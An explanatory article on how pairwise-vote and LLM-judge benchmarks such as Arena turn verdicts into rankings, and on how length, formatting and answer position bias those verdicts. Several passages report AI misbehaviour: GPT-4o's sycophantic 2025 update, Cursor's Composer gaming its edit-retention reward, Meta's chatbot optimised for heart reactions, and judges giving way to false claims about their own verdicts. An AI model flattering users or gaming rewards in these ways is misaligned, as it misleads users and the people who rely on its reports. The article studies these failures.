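# Hidden Biases in Feedback-Based Benchmarks of Language Models

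## How votes and judges' verdicts become a ranking

Feedback-based benchmarks rank language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by asking judges which of two answers to the same request they prefer. The judges may be members of the public, paid workers or other language models. A statistical model then turns their verdicts into one score for each language model. The best-known of these benchmarks is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in 2026.

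These benchmarks exist because much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. Most older tests of language models have one. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and HumanEval runs a model's code against test cases. Such tests are easy to mark, and anyone can repeat the marking. But a request for a condolence letter, or for advice on whether to leave a job, has better and worse answers and no single correct one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) raise a second objection to tests with answer keys in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the site's original design. A fixed set of questions can leak into the text on which later models train, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. To address both problems, they let people ask their own questions and compare the answers.

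### One comparison, from prompt to vote

A pairwise comparison on Arena, called a "battle", begins when a visitor types a prompt of their own, since the site doesn't set any questions. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The names appear only after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes that people cast after seeing the names, as well as votes from a separate mode where visitors pick the two models themselves.

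Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they saw no practical way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading rubric. People may give the same answer different marks, but they can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. The resulting record is limited because Arena keeps the prompt, the answers, the models' names and the vote, but the voter gives no reason. A vote is still explicit feedback, since the voter gives it on purpose. Implicit feedback is what an operator infers from behaviour, such as downloading a file or asking for a new answer, and it also lacks a reason. A stored collection of prompts, answer pairs and verdicts is called preference data.

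Arena excludes some votes before calculating the ranking. The original system used keywords to discard conversations that mentioned a model's or company's name, since a voter who knows which model wrote an answer is no longer judging it anonymously. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 the site also began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The 2024 paper describes one test for such users. It compares each of a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models and expresses the mismatch as a p-value. It then combines the p-values as the votes come in, since a long run of unusual votes is less likely to be due to chance than a single one.

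### Who gives the verdicts

Anyone can volunteer to vote on Arena. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This is reassuring about the votes' average quality, but experts and the crowd could still both favor the same superficial features.

Annotators are people whom a company or laboratory recruits, usually for pay, to label data according to instructions. There tend to be far fewer annotators than voters. Anthropic's HH dataset, an early and much-used collection of human preferences, holds 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or nearly 2,400 each on average. The Arena data of January 2024 average fewer than three conversations per voter. One annotator's habits can therefore affect a dataset much more than one voter's. SEAL Showdown,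 a leaderboard that the data-labelling company Scale AI opened in 2025, falls between the two arrangements. Its verdicts come from Scale's own network of contributors, and the company knows more about them than the operator of a public website knows about its visitors.

An LLM judge is a language model that gives the verdict in place of a person. The operator writes a prompt containing the question, both answers and an instruction to choose, and a program reads the choice from the reply. MT-Bench, released in 2023, applies this method to 80 two-turn questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the original judge. The judge can also score a single answer out of ten. The section on position covers the MT-Bench paper's tests of the judge for several biases. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions and reports how often each model's answer beats one from a fixed reference model. A later version corrects this win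 rate for answer length. Both benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, but they return to a fixed question list, which can leak, and their results depend on the choice of judge.

A reward model, another substitute for human voters, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its developers train it on preference data until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. Since July 2026, Arena has used a reward model to give new models a provisional score, in a system called AutoEval. AutoEval draws real prompts and answers from recent battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and converts the difference between the two answers' numbers into a probability that serves as a vote. Arena tested the method with a reward model whose training data ended in April 2026. For models released after that date, the provisional ranking had a correlation above 0.98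 with the ranking from live votes. The method therefore predicts votes well, but whatever sways the voters will very probably sway the reward model too, because it learned from their votes.

### From verdicts to scores

A simple win rate would be unfair as a score, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a form of logistic regression that dates from 1952. It gives every language model one strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

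P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change them. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale, for instance by setting one strength to zero.

To find the strengths, a program starts from trial values and uses them to calculate the probability of each recorded verdict. The penalty for each verdict is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. For example, if the trial values give A a 64% chance of beating B, the penalty is 0.45 if A won and 1.02 if B won. The program then adjusts all the strengths together to minimize the total penalty. A tie can be counted as half a win for each side, but this treats a tie between two excellent answers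 the same as a tie between two poor ones.

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, and without a correction the most frequent pairs would dominate the fit. The regression therefore weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair. The resulting scores estimate what the regression would produce if every pair were equally likely to appear.

A new vote changes scores indirectly, by adding one more penalty to the total at the next calculation. The best-fitting strengths then shift slightly, mostly for the two models in that battle. Chatbot Arena at first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which points pass between players after each game. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

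The published numbers still look like chess ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, treats this as a cosmetic rescaling that multiplies each strength by 400 and adds 1,000. By the chess convention, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The formula above uses natural logarithms, so its strengths must be multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to match that convention.

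A model that wins 64% of its battles against another, counting each tie as half a win, has odds of 0.64/0.36, or 1.78. The natural logarithm of 1.78 is about 0.575, and multiplying that by 174 gives a lead of about 100 points. If the losing model has the same advantage over a third, the gap between first and third is 200 points, and the formula predicts that the first will win 76% of battles against the third, even if the two have never been compared directly. This lets Arena place hundreds of models on one scale, assuming that a single number per model is enough to predict win rates.

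| Lead in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 34 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The first two rows come from the top of the leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the second model and 34 ahead of the fifteenth. A 34-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader to the fifteenth-placed model in only about 55 battles out of 100. Arena also adjusts these scores for style, so the percentages apply to answers of similar length and formatting. With gaps this small, anything that changes a few votes in a hundred can reorder the top of the leaderboard.

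Chance also affects votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, sampling error alone gives a model's score a 95% margin of roughly 22 points either way. Reducing that to seven points takes over 9,000 votes. Arena therefore shows each model's rank alongside a rank spread, the best and worst places consistent with all the models' confidence intervals. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release of the leaderboard's code, includes a ten-model example from public voting data. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second in it with 1,098 points, but its interval runs from 1,082 to 1,114, and its rank spread is second to sixth.

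### Arena's present form

Arena began as a project by university researchers, most of them at Berkeley, and is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In October 2026 it announced a funding round that valued it at $3.1 billion. Its text leaderboard covers 427 models and is based on 9,241,799 votes. Separate leaderboards rank models on images, video, search, documents and web development.

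Before releasing a model, developers can enter it on Arena under a codename and receive the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an outside critique, objected to undisclosed private testing, selective reporting of scores, and the larger share of Arena data that went to companies with proprietary models. A company that tests many variants and publishes the best score will tend to pick one whose score was partly due to luck. Arena still allows several variants, but it now labels a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the public release.

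Since 12 May 2026, Arena's rankings have included votes from battles that interrupt ordinary one-model chats. In the trial that began in March, Arena turned 10% of these chats into a comparison between two random models. These battles include the earlier conversation, and Arena notes that they contain longer and harder prompts and more coding.

A larger departure came on 4 June 2026 with Agent Arena, a leaderboard without pairwise votes. It ranks agents, meaning models that carry out tasks of many steps with tools such as web search or a command line. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what follows. At launch Arena combined five signals:

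- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages;
- whether the agent acted on corrections to the user's satisfaction;
- how quickly it recovered from command-line errors;
- whether it tried to use tools that do not exist.

For each signal, a model's score is its average outcome minus the average across all models. Its overall score is the mean of these differences. By 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) had data from 1,793,983 sessions on 49 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 12.19% above the average.

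The definitions of these signals are still changing. At first, the command-line signal covered only sessions in which something went wrong, so an agent got no credit for making no errors. In October, Arena replaced that measure with failures per command, and an LLM judge now decides whether a failure was the agent's fault. The Agent Arena Index followed on 18 November. Arena lists its four signals as task completion, praise versus complaint, response to corrections, and command-line reliability.

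Arena has also begun to measure things that a preference vote may miss. In July 2026 it opened a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. In October it added the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions and checks for failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely claiming to have finished work. The text leaderboard is still based on votes.

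### Where bias can enter

Collecting more votes shrinks the margin of error but does not remove an influence that pushes many verdicts the same way. A trait is any describable property by which two answers can differ, such as length or confidence. When a trait affects verdicts in a way the benchmark is not meant to reward, that effect is a bias. An answer's position on the screen can have a similar effect, although it is not a property of the text. Researchers have studied length, formatting and tone most. LLM judges may favour their own writing, and voters may punish a refusal whether or not it was justified. Operators can correct for an influence once someone has thought to measure it. Finding influences nobody has thought of is harder, and requires searching the preference data and then changing answers one trait at a time to see whether the verdict changes. All of this work is more difficult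 because votes are recorded without reasons.

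## Why a vote does not show what caused it

Arena tells visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs" and vote for it, and gives them no other criteria. One visitor may choose the more accurate answer and another the friendlier one, but both votes are recorded in the same way. Anyone who wants to know why a model ranks where it does has to infer the reasons from the votes.

### Two senses of implicit feedback

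Feedback can be implicit in two senses. In the first, people make a deliberate judgement without stating their criteria, as when they vote. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Feedback Forensics*, which presents a toolkit for measuring the traits that votes reward, that benchmarks of this sort never define a good personality for a chatbot, and the ranking becomes the de facto definition. In the second sense, which comes from search engines and recommender systems, people don't intend to judge anything. They click a link because they want to read the page, and the search company treats the click as a sign that the result was good. Accepting a chatbot's suggested edit is the same kind of behaviour.

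Companies turn to behaviour because only 1–3% of users deliberately give feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), by Chang, Gomez and colleagues, cites this figure. They recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers who were reading chatbots' answers. A reward model that used only the text predicted the workers' preferences with 55% accuracy, and adding the recordings raised this to 64%. But the recordings also depend on the length of the answer. The mouse follows the eyes closely on a long answer, because the reader has to scroll, and only weakly on a short one.

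Users' next messages are another source of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied logs of real conversations and found that more than half of the later user messages contained some feedback, usually a rephrased request or a complaint. Praise was rare and harder to interpret than it looks, because users often gave it when a model had gone along with an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to go further.

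Thumbs and emoji fall somewhere between the two senses. Chang and colleagues count a thumbs-up as explicit feedback, while *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a heart as implicit. Its data come from Meta's chatbot, where about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Users often add one to end a conversation warmly, so a heart may be little more than a way to say goodbye.

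User behaviour alone can mislead even about whether a response was good or bad. The coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model partly on whether users keep its edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often useful, but these came from a quirk in the reward. Cursor's staff noticed only because they were also tracking how often the model edited anything.

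### One win rate, several causes

Votes at least have a clear direction, but a simple calculation shows how little they reveal about causes. Suppose that models A and B are equal in substance. A's answer is the longer one in 90% of their battles, and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A then wins 60% of the battles in which it is longer and 40% of the rest:

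0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

A 58% win rate gives A a lead of about 56 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard. In another pair, C and D, C's answers are better and length does not affect voters. If C also wins 58% of the time, the basic Bradley-Terry model gives it the same 56-point lead, because the regression uses only which models met and which one won.

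The stored answers can separate the two cases if someone thinks to check length. A wins 60% of battles when its answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter, while C wins 58% either way. In 1,000 battles, A's answer would be shorter in about 100, which is enough to tell 40% from 58%. If A's answer were longer in 99% of battles, it would be shorter in only ten, and a win rate from ten battles has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. If A's answer were always longer, the comparison would be impossible. Even a clear difference between A's two win rates doesn't prove that length itself caused the votes. If longer answers contain more examples and voters like examples, the same 60% and 40% appear.

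More votes only make A's misleading win rate more precise. The two models are equal in substance, so they should have split their battles evenly, but the 95% interval for A's win rate narrows from about 48–68% after 100 votes to 57–59% after 10,000.

Random error is less harmful. If a fifth of voters clicked without reading, a model that would otherwise win 64% of its battles would win about 61%, and its lead would shrink from 100 points to 79. It would still be ahead, and more votes would make that clearer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) draws the same distinction between noise, which aggregation can remove, and influences from the wording or setting of the task, which it can't.

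### Prompts, answer pairs and labels

A preference dataset has three sources, and only one of them is the voter's judgement. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of a record as a product:

P(prompt) × P(two answers, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and answers).

The label records which answer the voter chose, and the first two factors limit what that choice can be about. Movva and colleagues call a trait a *measurable preference* if the paired answers in a dataset differ on it. If both answers to every prompt express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the labels can't show which values the voters prefer, however many labels there are. An *expressed preference* is a trait that predicts the label. When a trait doesn't predict the label, the voters may have been indifferent to it, or the paired answers may never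 have differed on it.

Two datasets of conversations about values, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much the answer pairs matter. Both gave annotators the same instruction about starting a conversation. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values. Its answers are similar in style and differ more in content, for instance in recommending luxury or budget options. A researcher could easily mistake this difference in the answers for a difference between the two groups of annotators.

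The choice of prompts can also make votes misleading. In Community Alignment, an answer that emphasizes sustainability has a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower than one of equal length that doesn't. Movva and colleagues looked at the conversations and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked, so the annotators seem to have been rejecting irrelevant material. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. Emphasis on sustainability does predict the label, so this is an expressed preference, but a reward model trained on these labels might give lower scores to answers that discuss sustainability even when the user wants to hear about it.

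### Why traits are hard to separate

Arena picks the models in a battle at random, so a model's win rate is a fair estimate of how often voters prefer its answers. But the traits of those answers, such as length, layout, tone and accuracy, are not randomly assigned. They come in a different combination for each model, and voters accept or reject the whole combination.

Findeis and colleagues measured some of these combinations in 10,000 English conversations from Arena, from June to August 2024. A language model labelled which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The researchers calculated a "strength" from −1 to 1 by multiplying the agreement between these labels and the votes, corrected for chance, by the share of pairs to which the trait applied. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confidence. But the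 answers labelled as more correct also tended to be longer, better formatted and more confident. The score for correctness might therefore reflect a preference for those other traits, or their scores might reflect a preference for correctness.

Unreliable labels are part of the difficulty. In a check on 101 comparisons, the labelling model agreed with human raters about which answer was wordier 95% of the time, but about which was more correct only 64% of the time. It may have labelled confident, well-organized answers as correct, a mistake voters might also make. Findeis and colleagues state that their figures do not establish what caused the votes or what the voters intended.

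A complete answer usually needs more words, so answers that are both complete and concise are rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use this example to explain why the effects of two traits can't be separated if the traits always occur together. They also tested what happens when two traits are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Using a dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, they generated verdicts from a rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They trained reward models on samples with different degrees of correlation between the two scores, then tested the models on new pairs.

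| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy where the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changes, so the usual test would not reveal the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the real data is close to the third row.

Another problem is that the people who vote also write the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a population of doctors and laypeople. Doctors ask about specialized topics, receive answers full of medical terms, and like such answers because of their profession. Jargon then looks popular in the pooled votes, although most people might dislike it. Expertise is a confounder here because it influences both how much jargon an answer contains and how the voter judges it.

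Their second experiment used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people judging helpfulness had written very different prompts from people judging harmlessness. Reward models trained on the data as collected did well when the prompt matched the judge's aim. Accuracy fell to just under 55% when the models had to rate helpfulness on a prompt from the harmlessness group, or the reverse. Mixing the prompts between the two groups improved this accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that researchers should vary traits deliberately instead of relying on whatever data users produce.

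### Why asking people is not enough

Asking voters for their reasons may not reveal what caused their votes. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they described differences between the stockings, and none of them mentioned position.

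Wu tested whether people judging chatbots do something similar. Fifty participants each read pairs of answers, chose the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never noticed one. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

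The experiment shows that people can give a fluent reason for a choice they never made, and these explanations were as long as the genuine ones and took as much time to write. It doesn't show that the votes were arbitrary. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so some participants may have forgotten which was which or trusted the website. Many choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Some explanations also fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of it. Stated reasons still carry some information. Movva and colleagues found that 60% of annotators' explanations matched a difference that the researchers' method had identified independently.

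LLM judges readily give reasons, but these can be just as unreliable. In a calm follow-up message, Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. The other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases, and in one example the judge then argued against its own earlier reasoning. Some of the objections depended on that reasoning being present in the conversation. When its first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%.

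### Prediction without explanation

Reward models learn from the choices directly, which avoids the problem of faulty self-reports, but any feature that helps predict the label can contribute to their scores. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, point out that neither such models nor summary statistics can show why one text won. Even high accuracy isn't enough to show this, because a model can predict the winner correctly from features that didn't influence the choice.

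At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart reaction. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live reaction rate. They then trained the chatbot to score well on this model. In live tests, hearts rose by 28% under the strongest setting, while separate measures of helpfulness and safety fell. Pushed too far, the training produced a chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model had correctly learned what attracts hearts, but its accuracy did not show what hearts stand for. They do carry some information, since users who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to return the following week.

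Accuracy can also stay high while the labels deteriorate. When Wu swapped the labels on a tenth of the training pairs, a reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Swapping half the labels removed all information about preference, and accuracy dropped to chance. But the correlation between the model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39, so a model that had learned nothing about people's preferences still tended to score longer answers higher.

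### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced most of these difficulties at once when it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

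OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

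Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. The test compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the update, and the results of the company's standard behaviour tests also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and chose to rely on the users' response. An A/B test can show that people respond better to a new version, but this one had no measure that could distinguish a more helpful answer from a more flattering one.

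In an earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if flattery wears thin, but continued use has many causes too. OpenAI's explanation is also tentative. Because it released several changes together, its account can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. (The company did later trace a stranger habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins, to flawed personality training.)

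### When an effect counts as a bias

Sycophancy is easy to condemn because OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it. Other traits are harder to judge. Whether a trait's proven effect on votes is a bias depends on what the votes should reward, and there are at least three ways to decide that.

One way to tell whether a preference is a bias is to ask whether the trait is irrelevant by construction. Nisbett and Wilson's stockings were identical, so any preference for those on the right had to be a bias. Length is similarly irrelevant if an experimenter pads an answer with repetition. But length can be relevant in ordinary answers on Arena, where voters are told to choose what fits their needs, because some people need a full explanation. A benchmark's designers can still decide to exclude length, as AlpacaEval's did in effect when they introduced a win rate corrected for it.

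Another standard compares verdicts with the truth or with expert judgement. By this standard, annotators are biased when they prefer an assertive answer to a truthful one, as they sometimes do according to earlier research cited in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Length can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate, from a model's explanation, how likely its answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Participants rated one answer at a time, so the study doesn't measure the size of any effect on votes, but it does show that length can pull judgement away from the truth.

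Experts favor longer answers less strongly than other annotators do. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several kinds of annotator judged the same 10,000 pairs, Findeis and colleagues found that the preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. If experts set the standard, most of the preference for longer answers is legitimate and only the excess is a bias. But length can sway experts too, and the comparison can't detect an error that everyone shares.

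The remaining standard is whether voters would disown the influence on reflection. Few shoppers would defend choosing stockings because they were on the right. Voters would probably differ about length. Someone who wanted detail would stand by the vote, while someone who had mistaken length for care might not. This standard respects voters' own aims, but it is hard to apply because Wu's participants so readily defended answers they had rejected. Wu also cites studies in which swapping the face people had chosen for another influenced their later choices, so asking voters to reconsider may change the preference it is meant to check.

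The choice of standard changes the size of the correction. In the example of models A and B, A's whole 56-point lead is bias if length is irrelevant by construction. But if experts judging the same answers would choose the longer one 56% of the time, they would give A a lead of about 33 points, and only the other 23 would count as bias.

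## Position: the effect of where and when an answer is shown

Moving an answer from one side of the screen to the other does not change its text, so any effect of position on verdicts is unrelated to the answer's quality. Position bias is also the easiest bias to measure in an LLM judge, because a program can swap the two answers and ask again, and the judge does not retain its earlier verdict.

### The swap test

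The test has four steps:

1. Give the judge a prompt with answer X in the first slot and answer Y in the second, and record its choice.
2. Exchange the answers and ask again in a new conversation.
3. Compare the verdicts. A judge that chooses X both times, or Y both times, is consistent. A judge that chooses the same slot both times has reversed its preference, because that slot held X in one order and Y in the other.
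4. Repeat this for many pairs, counting reversals that favour the first slot separately from those that favour the second.

Judging each pair in both orders can expose errors even when nobody knows which answer is better, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right. Inconsistency alone doesn't prove a position bias, so reversals that favor the first position are counted separately from those that favor the second. A judge that tossed a coin would reverse on half of all pairs, but its reversals would split evenly between the two positions, so a lopsided split suggests that position matters.

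Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice and gave the pairs of very similar answers to three judges. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most reversals favoured the first slot. Claude-v1 favoured it on 75% of pairs and never favoured the second, but part of this was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and most of its remaining reversals favoured the second slot.

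Newer judges still often change their choice when the order of the answers is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) tested four judges on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four language models summarised every article, and the researchers held each summary to about a tenth of the article's length to reduce the influence of length. With six pairings of models per article, each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose one summary each time. The judges changed their choice on between 24% and 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the prompt placed the article before or after the summaries.

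| Judge | Place of the article | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% |

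In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when it came after them. A correction estimated with one prompt layout could therefore increase the bias with another.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. The pairs with reversals were only slightly more similar than the others, averaging 0.876 against 0.868 on a measure that reaches 1 for identical texts, so the reversals did not come from a small group of near-identical pairs. All the summaries were similar, as were the answers in the MT-Bench test, so these rates probably overstate how often position decides a comparison between a strong model and a weak one. They are more relevant to the top of a leaderboard, where the models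 are close.

Some reversals are ordinary noise. When given the same prompt again, GPT-5-mini changed 11–13% of its choices and GPT-OSS-120b 12–15%, while GPT-4o-mini changed less than 3%. The even split in the table's last row may therefore have little to do with position. When a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs among three summaries, its preferences were circular (*a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*) in no more than 1.7% of cases.

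Other recent tests have found inconsistency on a similar scale. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbots' answers, reports an average swap error of 31.4% across eight judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the small Llama 3 8B, which is worse than a coin toss. Judges also differ in which slot they favour. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges in seven languages and found that they generally favoured the first answer. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs of summaries and the first slot in both orders for only one.

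### Letting the judge answer "equal"

Zarei and colleagues repeated their test with "Equal" as a third option, which should help if judges fall back on position when undecided. Judges chose the same slot twice less often in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But they sometimes picked a summary in one order and answered "Equal" in the other, and when both kinds of inconsistency are counted, the total rose in six of the eight combinations. With the article first, GPT-5-mini chose the same slot twice on 12.8% of pairs, down from 27.1%, but it answered "Equal" in only one order on another 26.4%.

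Mentioning the option of a tie in the prompt changed DeepSeek-V3.1's choices between the summaries, even though the model declared a tie for just one of its 1,200 pairs with the article first. Its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

In a more elaborate procedure, each judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary, then compared the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, with ties allowed. Inconsistency was 44–65% lower than when judges applied the same four criteria without the analysis or the ties. Much of this reduction came from ties. Judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9–29%. That may be the right result for summaries of equal quality, but it leaves few verdicts for building a ranking. The study had no human verdicts to check whether the ties were correct.

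### What randomising the order does

A cheaper approach is to put the answers in a random order and judge each pair once. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, analyse what this does to scores by adding a position effect to the Bradley-Terry model. If answer X is stronger than its rival by *d*, and the judge favours the first slot by *b*, then

P(X wins when first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

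P(X wins when second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b))).

Both *d* and *b* are differences in the natural logarithm of the odds (the logit scale). If *d* is 0.2, an unbiased judge would choose X 55% of the time. A judge with a *b* of 2 would choose X 90% of the time when it comes first and 14% when it comes second. If the order is random, the biased judge would choose X 52% of the time, the average of the two. A position effect of this size is large but plausible. *BayesJudge* reports position coefficients of about −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35 for three judges, where a negative number favours the second slot, although its scale may not match this one exactly.

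Randomising keeps the models in the right order, because X still wins more than half the time. Cai and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite position effect. But the estimated gap between the models shrinks, because a win rate of 52% implies a difference in strength of 0.08 instead of 0.2, or about 15 Arena points instead of 35. Telling the better model from an equal one then takes five to six times as many comparisons.

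For closely matched models, the share of the gap that remains is about 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the judge would choose the favoured slot if the answers were equally good. The gap shrinks by only 1% when *p* is 55%, but by 25% at 75% and by 58% at 88%, the figure in the example. Larger gaps shrink by a smaller proportion, so the averaged verdicts no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

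A random order is also balanced only on average. In 100 comparisons, there is an 18% chance that X will come first 45 times or fewer. If it comes first exactly 45 times, its expected win rate is 48%, so X will probably look like the worse model even though it is the better one.

### Swapping, ties and a position term

Judging every pair in both orders removes this imbalance but requires twice as many judgments. The operator must then decide how to score pairs with inconsistent verdicts. Zheng and colleagues awarded a win only to an answer that won in both orders and called everything else a tie. In the example, assuming that the two verdicts are independent, X wins twice on 13% of pairs and loses twice on 9%. The rest, more than three quarters, become ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives X 52% again, because this is equivalent to averaging the two orders.

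Discarding the ties gives X 60%, which is too high. The position effect cancels out, but the apparent difference in strength doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 because an answer now has to win twice.

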